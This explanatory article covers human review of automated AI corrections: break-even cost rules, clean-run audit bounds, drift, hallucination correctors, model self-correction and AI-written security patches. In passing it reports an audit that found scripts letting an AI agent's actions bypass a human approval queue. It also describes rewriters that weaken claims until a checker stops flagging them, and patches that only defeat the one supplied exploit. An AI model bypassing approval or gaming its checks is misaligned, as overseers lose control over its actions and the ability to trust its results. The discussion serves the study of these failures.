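# Human review of automated AI corrections: when to keep people in the loop and when to automate

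## What an automated correction is, and how to decide who checks it

An automated correction is a change that software makes or proposes to existing text, code, data or a decision because it classifies the existing version as wrong or improvable. For example, a phone's autocorrect replaces "teh" with "the". It may also over-correct, which means changing something that was right, such as replacing the surname Hsu with "Hue". AI systems now also rewrite false statements in AI-written text, patch security flaws in software and advise doctors to change a treatment, and any of these corrections can be wrong. Whoever runs such a system has to decide which corrections a person checks, and whether to check them before or after they take effect.

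Software can apply a correction, send it to a person, or leave the original alone. A keyboard, for example, can replace a word, suggest a replacement and wait for a tap, or do nothing. Doing nothing is sometimes best. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to collect facts about battery experiments from web pages and papers. The model has to back every value with a word-for-word quotation, and if it finds none, the field stays "not stated". The paper argues that a plausible guess, such as a battery's chemistry inferred from the name of a dataset, does more damage than a gap because it corrupts every later analysis without anyone noticing.

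### Who looks, and when

Prior approval means that a person must accept the correction before it takes effect. Engineers often call this having a human in the loop. In its strictest form, a person approves every case. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool can pay for itself even then if checking an output costs much less than producing it, as when software copies fields out of a form, but not if checking costs nearly as much as making the decision. The approval step has to be built into the software as well as written into the policy. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes building an approval queue for decisions that an AI agent had no permission to make. An audit later found scripts that let actions bypass the queue when a component was missing.

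With approval of selected cases, people review only some of the corrections. The system scores each correction. Those that reach the release threshold take effect without review, and the rest wait for a person. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* describes filters of this kind for software that extracts data from documents. The two measures of such a system's performance are the automation rate, which is the share of corrections that take effect without review, and the released error rate, which is the share of those corrections that are wrong. One system can have several thresholds. Zhu and colleagues set a strict one for a battery's chemistry and capacity, so that people almost always review those fields, and a looser one for descriptive details.

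They calculate the errors that get through as the automation rate times the error rate among released corrections, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers miss errors, the result is too low. Suppose a system releases 80 of 100 corrections and 1% of those are wrong, which is 0.8 errors on average. The other 20 go to a reviewer because they look doubtful, and two of them are wrong. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, another 0.8 get through on average, so a reviewer has checked half of the errors that get through.

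Under later review, commonly called human on the loop, a correction takes effect first, and a person may check or undo it afterwards. This depends on an override, meaning a person's power to reject, undo or halt the system's corrections. If the reviewer is away, all the corrections still go through, whereas under prior approval they would stop.

The least human review an operator can keep is an audit sample alone, in which a person checks a random selection of cases after release. This does little to protect any particular customer, since most wrong corrections never enter the sample. The operator uses it to measure the error rate among released cases and decide when more human review is needed.

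An operator can move a system from heavy human involvement to light through a staged handover, which removes the need for prior approval step by step, depending on measured results. The handover often begins with a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the system runs on real cases and records its decisions without acting on them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) describes one such sequence for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It starts with a silent trial, then has a person verify the outputs, then automates a few low-risk fields, and only later widens the scope. At every stage the operator can still go back to the last approved version or shut the system off.

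### When a review pays for itself

Take a firm whose software corrects the amounts that clerks have copied from supplier invoices into its ledger. Whether a person should check a correction first depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the correction is wrong;
- L, the loss if a wrong correction takes effect;
- d, the share of wrong corrections that a reviewer catches;
- c, the cost of one review, including the delay and the good corrections that reviewers wrongly reject.

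A review prevents a loss only when the correction is wrong and the reviewer notices. That happens with probability p × d, so a review saves p × d × L on average, and it pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a wrong correction costs the firm $500 (L), reviewers catch 60% of wrong corrections (d), and each review costs $5 (c). If 2% of corrections are wrong, a review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6 on average, $1 more than it costs. Over a thousand corrections, the firm spends $5,000 on reviewers, who catch 12 of the 20 wrong ones and save $6,000. If 0.5% are wrong, a review saves $1.50 on average, so the firm loses $3.50 per review. The break-even error rate is c ÷ (d × L), here about 1.7%.

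Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, traces it to the quality statistician W. Edwards Deming. In 1986, Deming proposed that a factory inspect all incoming parts if the share of defective ones exceeds the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and otherwise inspect none. This is the same rule with a perfect inspector (d = 100%). It would put the invoice firm's break-even at 1%, but the firm's reviewers miss some errors, which raises it to 1.7%. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists among the assumptions of Deming's rule that the finished product will be tested and that a bad part will make it fail. A wrong figure in a ledger may never be tested later, so L is much harder to know.

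Lonkar derives the rule for AI in a slightly more general form. If r is the chance that an error remains after review, review is cheaper when (p − r) × L exceeds c. When the only remaining errors are those the reviewer misses, r equals p × (1 − d), which gives the formula above. But r can also include errors that reviewers introduce. If they introduce as many as they remove, r equals p and even a free review gains nothing. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

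The cost c should be estimated as carefully as the loss. Lonkar distinguishes four outcomes of a review, of which only the first saves anything: the reviewer fixes a machine error, accepts a machine error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. For the invoice firm, the $5 might consist of $3 for four minutes of a clerk's time at $45 an hour, $1 for the delay, and $1 because the clerk rejects one in twenty good corrections, each worth $20. The cost of delay also varies. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who have other work waiting, so each extra minute on one draft delays everything behind it. The busier they are, the riskier a draft has to be before it is worth checking.

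So far the comparison has been between reviewing a correction and applying it unseen. It leaves out the option of keeping the original. If a good correction is worth $20 and the other figures stay as they are, the average gain per correction looks like this:

| Chance that the correction is wrong | Apply unseen | Send to a reviewer | Leave the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $17.40 | $13.90 | $0 |
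| 2% | $9.60 | $10.60 | $0 |
| 5% | −$6.00 | $4.00 | $0 |
| 10% | −$32.00 | −$7.00 | $0 |

Human review is the best choice only when between about 1.7% and 6.8% of the corrections are wrong. Above that range, the firm should switch the corrections off. For example, a system that is wrong one time in ten isn't worth using, even with a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors.

A reviewer can also check only part of a draft, and spending more time raises d. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gave an AI reviewer short financial briefs with nine figures each, some with one planted error, and limited how many figures it could look up. One lookup caught 32% of the errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. The experiment counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 600. At an error rate of 2%, a full check takes 27 minutes and saves 12 on average, while a single lookup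 takes 3 and saves nearly 4, so only the single lookup saves more time than it takes. The sample was small, with 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups, and a human reviewer might search quite differently.

### New systems, irreversible changes and weak reviewers

The rule requires a value for p, which is unknown for a new system. A vendor's accuracy figure describes performance on the vendor's data, so the operator has to guess. Lijo models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find an error in a draft, where a missed error takes ten hours to fix. Checking then saves time whenever more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. At error rates well above that, a worker who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold loses about 33 minutes per task, including the time spent fixing missed errors, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses about 7 minutes to unnecessary checking. So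 while p is unknown, reviewing too much wastes less time than reviewing too little.

Lijo's experiment shows how underestimating p, the more serious mistake, can make a reviewer miss errors it would otherwise have caught. When the AI reviewer learned the true error rate, 30%, it let no wrong figures through. When its instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. The result concerns one AI model whose instructions spelled out the costs, so it is weak evidence about people.

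Early reviews are also useful because every verdict helps to estimate p. If the invoice firm's true error rate is 0.5%, its first 300 reviews lose about $1,050 on the simple accounting, but the firm needed either those reviews or a silent trial graded by people to learn that the rate was so low.

High stakes favour review more directly. Raising L from $500 to $50,000 lowers the break-even error rate from 1.7% to one in 6,000. L depends largely on whether anyone can undo the correction. In software, a proposed code change is called a pull request on the hosting site GitHub and a diff at Meta. After it has been merged into the program's main version, engineers can often undo it with a revert. If they do so within the hour, L is an hour's harm plus the trouble of reverting. However, they can't recover deleted data that has no backup.

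Jarmak therefore treats each class of action separately. If a service restarts badly, restarting it again will often fix it. Changing the passwords and keys that programs use to reach each other may lock out the people who would have to repair the damage, and hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that an agent can change them safely. Jarmak's own agents may restart services without asking, but they must get confirmation every time before deleting a branch, which is a separate line of work on the code. For actions that are irreversible or could do very wide damage, Jarmak recommends always requiring human approval, however many times the agent has succeeded.

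A correction that is reversible in principle can be hard to undo in practice, because someone must first notice the error, and by then the correction may have triggered other actions. A wrong invoice amount is easy to change while it sits in the ledger and much harder to recover once the bank has paid it. Lonkar therefore keeps whatever authorisation a firm already requires for payments, however well the software reads. Lonkar also objects to judging such systems by an average, because many harmless successes can outweigh a few disastrous errors. Lonkar instead proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a flipped minus sign, and a system that exceeds any one of them does not qualify for automation. That seems the sounder approach where nobody can credibly estimate L.

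A poor reviewer weakens the case for review. If the invoice clerk catches 20% of wrong corrections instead of 60%, a review at p = 2% saves $2 and no longer covers its cost. One common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Another is that the reviewer is worse at the task than the AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person lowered performance when the AI alone outperformed the person, though most of those experiments used older and simpler systems. They suggest planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find. The share found is a direct estimate of d, which is easier to get than most of the other numbers in the rule.

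A low d doesn't mean the corrections are safe, though. At p = 5%, a review by the clerk who catches 20% of the wrong corrections saves exactly what it costs, so the firm loses $6 per correction with or without the check. Until it has a better reviewer or a better corrector, the firm should leave the ledger uncorrected.

### How many clean cases are enough

To stop requiring prior approval, the operator has to show that p is low, usually from a run of checked cases in which nobody found an error. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for interpreting such runs, using the example of surgeons who reported operations without complications. If no errors turn up in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

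If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, since at any higher error rate a clean run would be even less likely. For small p, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is therefore about 10% after 30 clean cases, 3% after 100 and 1% after 300. Lonkar calculates that getting below 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean cases.

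A small audit can easily miss a problem. By the same formula, if 2% of corrections are wrong, an audit of 100 has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding no errors. With 300 cases, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Finding one error in 300, rather than none, raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The invoice firm's target is its break-even rate of 1.7%, so it needs about 180 clean cases before it can say with 95% confidence that review no longer pays. This test is arguably too strict, because the cost rule uses the average error rate, which is likely to be well below the upper bound. Baudin calculates the average with a formula of Laplace's, which puts the chance that the next case is wrong at 1/(n + 2) after n clean cases, if every error rate was equally likely at the start. By that formula, the firm could stop reviewing after about 60 clean cases. Lijo's lopsided losses are a reason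 to wait for 180 and be fairly sure. Lijo's own example, with its threshold of 0.85%, requires 352 clean audits.

The higher the stakes, the more evidence the firm needs before it automates an action. At L = $50,000, it would need about 18,000 clean cases. Jarmak concludes that when failures are rare and severe, a deployment may never accumulate enough cases to detect them, and then even a spotless record alone can't justify automating the action.

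The 3/n bound depends on three easily broken conditions. First, the auditor has to draw the cases at random from those that the system released. Cases that people reviewed because they looked doubtful are a poor substitute, and if only those are ever checked, the data have a gap known as selective labels. Second, the cases have to be independent. Lonkar warns that a hundred invoices on one supplier's template are nothing like a hundred separate trials, because the software will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Third, the auditor has to recognise any error in the cases they check. If auditors catch only 60% of the errors, 300 clean cases count as about 180, and the bound rises from 1% to 1.7%. An audit can be slower and more thorough than routine review, and it should be, because missed errors weaken the bound.

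### Drift

An audit describes how the system performed at the time, on the cases it was then receiving. Drift is a gradual or sudden departure from those conditions, such as when a supplier redesigns its invoices, the firm starts buying in another currency, or the vendor updates the model. Lonkar separates changes in the inputs from changes in performance, because an operator can detect changes in the inputs without anyone judging the outputs. More blurred scans or unfamiliar templates are a reason to investigate, but only human review of fresh cases can show whether the software still reads correctly. A new prompt, threshold or image-preparation step calls for requalification as much as a new model does, since each can change the outcome. Jarmak makes the same point about track records, which apply only to the configuration that produced them.

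Under prior approval, a reviewer would have a chance to notice the change as odd corrections accumulated. After the handover, the audit sample may be the only set of corrections anyone checks. Suppose the invoice firm releases 2,000 corrections a week and audits 50 of them, at a cost of $250. An update to the model then raises the error rate from 0.5% to 3%. The audit has a 78% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and a 95% chance by the end of the second. The extra errors cost the firm $25,000 in each of those weeks.

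One error in a weekly sample is not enough reason for alarm here, because even at the old rate of 0.5%, about one sample in five would contain an error. The firm would do better to check a larger sample the next day. A single error is stronger evidence of a change when errors used to be rarer. In Baudin's example, a car-parts supplier has had three defects in a million units, so one more bad part is strong evidence that something in the process has changed. He advises reporting the problem to the supplier and inspecting every unit again until performance has recovered.

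## Software that corrects false statements in AI-written text

Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they write fluent statements that are false or that their source documents don't support. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents for the model to answer from, makes hallucinations rarer but doesn't eliminate them. SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025) cites an estimate that they still occur in 3% to 10% of queries, depending on the model. Most products that deal with the problem flag or block doubtful answers. A hallucination corrector rewrites them, so it can also turn a true statement into a false one.

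### From detection to edit

Vectara, which sells AI search and agent software to companies, launched its Hallucination Corrector in May 2025. VentureBeat describes five steps:

1. A language model writes an answer from source documents.
2. A detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), looks for statements that the documents don't support.
3. If its score passes a threshold, the corrector starts.
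4. The corrector changes as few words as it can.
5. It explains what was wrong and why.

The threshold in step 3 determines which answers the software edits. It doesn't determine whether an edited answer can be released, because the score is for the original answer.

Customers can set up their own programs to publish the corrected text immediately or show it to an editor first. Vectara refers to suggested corrections in its launch post, but promises "set and forget guardrails" on its marketing page, *Guardian Agents for Trusted and Scalable AI*. VentureBeat advises customers to keep human oversight.

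Vectara's *Correct Hallucinations API Definition*, a manual for programmers, includes an example in which a draft dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1920 and names France, Britain, Italy and Japan as its main negotiators. The source document gives the date as 28 June 1919 and mentions only the role of the United States. The corrector changes 1920 to 1919 and Japan to the United States. The corrected text is historically accurate, but it still names France, Britain and Italy, which the source doesn't support. If the corrector finds no support for any of a text, it returns an empty one, which a program will publish if it doesn't check the output first.

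Microsoft had announced a preview of a similar feature in September 2024, in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (2024). The feature is part of Azure AI Content Safety, a service that screens AI output. According to The Decoder, Microsoft stressed at the time that the tool makes text more consistent with its sources but does not guarantee accuracy. In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation, *Groundedness detection*, still labelled correction a preview. The feature supports only English, and Microsoft lists less manual review among its benefits.

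The accuracy of a correction depends on the source. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the AI answers 5%, and the source gives a rate of 4.5% as of July 2024. The software changes the answer to 4.5% and leaves out the date. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the software has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

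### Who grades the corrector

Vectara says its system cuts the hallucination rate of models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to below 1%. VentureBeat reports the figure without naming the test set or describing the method. This rate doesn't separate errors the corrector left in from errors it added, and a corrector could also reach it by deleting most of the text.

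Vectara's *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* describes an earlier version of the corrector in more detail. The company ran summaries from 15 models through it and reported a marked improvement. It scored the results with HHEM, its own detector, which also triggers the corrections in the product that VentureBeat describes.

Using the same detector to find false statements and to grade the corrected text inflates the score. A false statement that the detector misses never reaches the corrector, and the detector will probably miss it again when grading. If the detector wrongly flags a true statement, the score improves when the corrector changes or deletes it. A corrector that keeps editing until the detector flags nothing gets a perfect score, even if errors remain.

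Vectara also published some of the earlier version's failures. In one, the source listed the director and cast of the film *Easy A*, and the AI's summary included a made-up plot in which a student turns to a dating website after her boyfriend leaves her. The corrector removed the mention of the boyfriend but kept the dating website, which the source doesn't support either.

Vectara's *HCMBench* describes an open-source test kit that the company released alongside its corrector. The kit runs a corrector on texts from four public datasets, scores the results with several detectors, and compares them with an "identity" baseline that changes nothing. It also measures how much of the original wording survives, to catch wholesale rewriting. Vectara tested two versions of its own corrector by majority vote of three graders, HHEM and two from outside the company, and both versions clearly beat the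 baseline. This is fairer than grading with HHEM alone, since the other two can outvote it. But all three graders are automatic, and overlap in wording can't show whether the changed words were right, since a single wrong digit in a drug dose would hardly affect it.

The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of corrector. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) tested three repairs on 916 answers that a detector had flagged: deleting each unsupported claim, replacing it with source text, or rewriting it. Three AI judges then checked for remaining hallucinations. Deletion cut the share of faulty answers from 94% to 54% according to one judge, but only from 99% to 95% according to another. Before any repair, the judges had also found hallucinations in 74% to 98% of the answers that human annotators had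 marked clean.

All three judges ranked deletion first, although it kept only 64% of the text, compared with 80% for rewriting. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a system can look arbitrarily good on such a measure by deleting more. Surviving text isn't necessarily useful. In one case the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a complaint about its menu, and the complaint counted as retained content.

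### Why a corrector can do more harm than good

Suleman Kazi of Vectara gave VentureBeat the example of a science fiction novel in which the sky is red. A rigid corrector might change "red" to "blue" in a summary of the book, making a correct summary wrong. A corrector that checked the summary against the novel would keep "red". This kind of error can happen when the model's general knowledge overrides the source, or when the corrector has no source to check against.

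How much this over-correction matters depends on how many false statements there were to begin with. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 statements, the detector finds 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. The corrector then repairs 90% of the flagged false statements and damages 30% of the flagged true ones.

| | 50 false at the start | 10 false at the start |
|---|---|---|
| False, and the detector misses them | 10.0 | 2.0 |
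| False, and the corrector fails to repair them | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| True, and the corrector makes them false | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| False at the end | about 28 | about 18 |

The software removes almost half of the errors from a text with 50 false statements, but when the text has only 10, it adds more errors than it removes. Nearly all of the text is true in both cases, so the software makes about the same number of true statements false, but the text with 10 has far fewer errors to correct.

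Overall, this software repairs 72% of false statements (0.8 × 0.9) and damages 1.5% of true ones (0.05 × 0.3). If q is the share of statements that are false at the start, it does more good than harm when

0.72 × q > 0.015 × (1 − q),

which means when q is above about 2%. The usual estimates of 3% to 10% might seem safely above that, but they count queries, not statements. If 6% of answers contain one false statement each, and an answer has six statements, then only 1% of the statements are false and this corrector would make the text worse.

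Correction models do edit text that has no errors. *CLFEC* (2026), a test of correcting professional Chinese writing, counts edits per 100 characters. On error-free text, where the right number is zero, one small model made 0.34, compared with 0.48 on text with a mixture of language and factual errors. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) reports that over-correction of nearly clean text is also a recurring problem in repairing transcripts of scanned documents. In its experiments, a model that was given the exact location of every error and asked for a replacement at each one roughly doubled the transcript's error score. The same model did better when it rewrote whole passages and software then undid every change outside the known error locations, though a working system would have to guess those locations.

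### An independent test in cardiology

The rates in the table are invented, but Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) measured the corresponding rates for their own corrector in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 clinical questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into single claims and compared them with passages from European treatment guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim that the smaller model had refuted, for up to three rounds. The experiment used four ways of retrieving the passages, with three runs of each, and produced 1,920 final answers.

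On the first pass, the checker flagged 606 claims as false. A manual audit, with a practising doctor confirming the errors, found that only 284 of the claims (47%) were wrong. The checker had misjudged another 235, which agreed with the guidelines. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different edition of a guideline. In the invented example with 50 false statements, about the same share of flags is correct (46%).

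Many of the 606 were repeats. With each claim counted once, the system fully corrected 38 of 59 genuine errors (64%). It also introduced errors into 15 of the 75 correct claims that the checker had wrongly flagged (20%). Masimov and colleagues attribute this damage to the rewriter's instructions. When the checker flags a correct claim, no truthful edit can resolve the flag, so the rewriter may introduce an error, weaken the claim until the checker stops flagging it, or run out of rounds. Of the 49 genuine errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers, 17 came from the correction process.

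Masimov and colleagues conclude that correction reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold, from 284 claims to 32 faulty answers, or 1.7% of the total. This overstates the improvement because it compares claims with answers. Counted in claims, the errors fell from 284 to 49, about sixfold. The comparison also includes only the errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. When the doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, five were wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 across the experiment. If the later rounds left those untouched, the total fell by a third, from about 736 errors to about 501. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only five errors, and the true number of wrong accepted claims could be anywhere from 95 to 963. The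 corrector still did more good than harm, but it probably missed more errors than it found.

Mulakkayala and colleagues found similar weaknesses in general-purpose text. Their checker caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but human annotators had marked no fault in 60% of the claims it flagged. The first detector let most clean answers through unedited. The system edited 83.5% of the rest, or about 8% of all the clean answers in the test set.

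### Correction without outside evidence

Some systems ask a model to reconsider its answer without giving it documents to check against, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) later found that fourteen models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors appeared to come from a user. Adding the word "Wait" removed most of this difference, so the models could fix such errors but often didn't.

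In more recent work, the effect of revision varied with the model and the task. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 downloadable models to revise their answers to three kinds of question. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on telling causes from correlations. On the reading questions, when stronger instructions pushed models to change their answers, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

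Zhang's formula for the effect has the same structure as the calculation above. The gain is the share of wrong answers times the rate at which revision fixes them, minus the share of right answers times the rate at which revision breaks them. One model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, started with 1,220 of 1,319 mathematics answers right. Revision fixed 27 of the 99 wrong answers (27%) but broke 31 of the right ones (2.5%), leaving the model with four fewer right answers. The model often reached its token limit while reasoning, so the exact rates might differ with a higher limit, but a strong model will always have many more right answers that revision could break than wrong ones it could fix.

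A stronger model's errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper suggests this is because stronger models make deeper mistakes.

Self-correction works much better when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, used logic puzzles in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable to make a formula true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to test by putting the values in. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and never broke more than 2.1% of a model's answers. On very hard expert questions, by contrast, revision fixed 10.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and broke 9.3%, a net gain of about one percentage point. In the word game Codenames, Claude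 Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in 99% of turns and scored worse.

Some of the large gains in this literature may come from formatting. A grading program marks an answer wrong if it can't find the answer in the text, and a second attempt may present the same answer more clearly. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated formatting changes from real corrections, mostly in small and medium-sized models, and found that most of the large apparent gains disappeared. This is a reason to doubt the biggest improvement in Zhang's mathematics tests, Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17% to 43%.

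Repeated self-correction also has limits. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models check their answers, look for the faulty step and try again from there. Overall, this corrects more answers than it spoils. But with each round, the models get worse at recognising which of the answers still being revised are already correct, so more rounds put more correct answers at risk.

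### When a person should see the edit

A low error rate in the original text is the least obvious reason for prior approval. In the example with 10 false statements, the software flags about 58 statements and damages 15 true ones. If reviewers caught 60% of the damaging edits, as the invoice clerks did, the final number of errors would fall from about 18 to 9. That is only one fewer than if the text were left alone, and it takes 58 reviews. Under the cost rule, the operator will often do better to switch the corrector off or use a stricter detector threshold, tuned on cases that experts have labelled. With 50 false statements, unreviewed edits already reduce the number of errors to 28, and about 88 reviews would reduce it to 20. Whether those reviews are worthwhile depends on the cost of a false statement.

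When the stakes are high, more of a text's statements must be wrong before unreviewed corrections are worthwhile. Zhang proposes giving extra weight to the harm of turning a right answer into a wrong one. If a new error counts five times as much as an old one, the break-even error rate in the example rises from 2% to about 9% of statements. A new error may well be worse, because readers might be less careful with a text that software has already corrected. In medicine, even small changes can do harm. Most of the genuine errors in the cardiology audit were slightly wrong thresholds or recommendations of the wrong strength, which a reviewer without the guideline open could easily miss.

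A person should approve any factual edit when there is no source to check against, or when the source is out of date or doesn't cover the point, because the software is only replacing one guess with another. The 50 cardiology claims that were correct according to other sources show that an unsupported claim can still be correct, so adding a note asking for a source is safer than rewriting the claim. Answers that software can test directly, such as the logic puzzles, don't need human review at this stage.

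Reviewing edits can't catch errors that the detector missed, since those statements are never edited. Masimov and colleagues suggest asking a second model and sending the disagreements to people. Of the claims their first checker accepted, 3 of the 11 that the second model disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 others. The numbers are small, but if the difference holds, a doctor's time would be much better spent on disputed claims than on a random selection. Running the first checker three times found 71% to 80% of the confirmed errors, compared with 36% to 41% in a single run, though more runs can also flag more correct claims.

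Some corrections can reasonably take effect without human review. In another of Microsoft's examples, an internal summary gives a product's version as 2.1, while the source gives it as 2.2. The correction is easy to check later and undo if the source is the official release notes, such errors are common, and the operator keeps the original text.

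## AI-written patches for security flaws

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, such as reading private data or running commands on someone else's server. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Language models now find flaws faster than developers can fix them, and many developers have started asking the models to write the patches too. In the earlier examples, an operator who distrusted a correction could safely keep the original. Rejecting a patch is also risky, because it leaves a known flaw in the program.

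### What a patch has to do

A good patch closes every route by which an attacker can reach the flaw and leaves the program's other behaviour unchanged. Both requirements are hard to test. People who report a flaw usually supply an exploit, an input that triggers it, and the simplest check is to run that input on the patched program. If the exploit fails, the patch has closed that route, but others may still be open. The project's existing tests show whether older features still work, but only in the cases they cover.

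Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from PHP, a programming language for websites. Its range() function builds a list of values, and it crashed when a programmer gave it a number and an empty list, because the code mistook the two for text. PHP's developers corrected the condition that decides whether to treat the values as text. A cruder patch raises an error just before the crash unless both values are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass all of PHP's older tests, but the cruder one also rejects valid calls that mix numbers and text, such as range(9.9, '0'). Only a test that the developers added with their own fix detects this problem.

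A patch can also be too narrow. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Mruby's compiler translates a program into instructions, and its interpreter runs them. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in its code, it sometimes didn't, and the interpreter crashed when it tried to read the missing list. The developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the reported exploit but left similar operations open to the same attack. If the first argument was a list, the patched program continued with the wrong arguments without warning.

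Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. Shen and colleagues looked at patches by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for 92 flaws whose official fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. In 64% of cases, the agent still changed one of the listed functions, and its patch stopped the exploit.

### 1Password's test of two models

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested how well AI models patch difficult flaws. 1Password, the password manager company where they worked, published their study, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, in August 2026. They chose six serious flaws in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim and three other programs. Developers had disclosed all six between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. Each official fix was complex and changed several files,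 functions or code paths.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per flaw, 20 for every combination of three working modes and nine prompts, for a total of 6,480 patches. The model had one try in the first mode, could revise its patch with the help of an automatic check in the second, and could explore freely in the third. The prompts differed in style and completeness, and some gave false information about the cause of the flaw or the right fix. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

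Two AI graders then judged each patch: a fresh session of the model that had written it, and the other model. The published figures average the two verdicts, and people reviewed some of the patches. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

- 26.0% of the patches were clean fixes, which closed the flaw and did no harm.
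- 20.1% closed the flaw and added no new one, but wrongly changed other behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid inputs.
- 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both.

Accurate guidance raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, but the researchers had expected more than 67%. Wrong information about the cause or the fix lowered the share to 15%. Over a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. For example, in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI software, user input could reach a component that would run it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, which blocks the known attack but leaves the dangerous component in place. The proper fix replaces that component with a restricted one.

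### What the 26% and the 86% measure

The security firm Trail of Bits objected in September 2026, in a post called *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. The firm has a stake in the matter, since it writes patches with AI in a joint project with OpenAI, and the study had criticised one of them. But it worked from the study's published code and data, and its objections are specific:

- The clean-fix rate ranged from 3% to 60% across the six flaws, so the average depends heavily on which flaws the researchers picked.
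- Two of the nine prompts told the model to apply the wrong fix. They account for 22% of the data.
- One working mode barred the model from building or running the code. It accounts for 36% of the data.
- Neither model ran at its highest reasoning setting.

Trail of Bits then counted only the trials in which the model could run code and wasn't told to apply a wrong fix. Of the 3,067 patches from those trials, 2,634 (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

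The 86% is the share of patches that stopped one known attack under good working conditions. Models that had the exploit to test against were told to stop once their patch defeated it, so a high score is unsurprising. The 26% is the share that AI graders judged complete and harmless, averaged over good and bad conditions. Trail of Bits doesn't report how many of its 3,067 patches were complete and harmless under good conditions, which is the figure a developer would want. Excluding only the wrong-fix prompts would raise the 26% to about 29%, if their rate was the 15% that 1Password reports for wrong information. Excluding the trials without testing might change it more.

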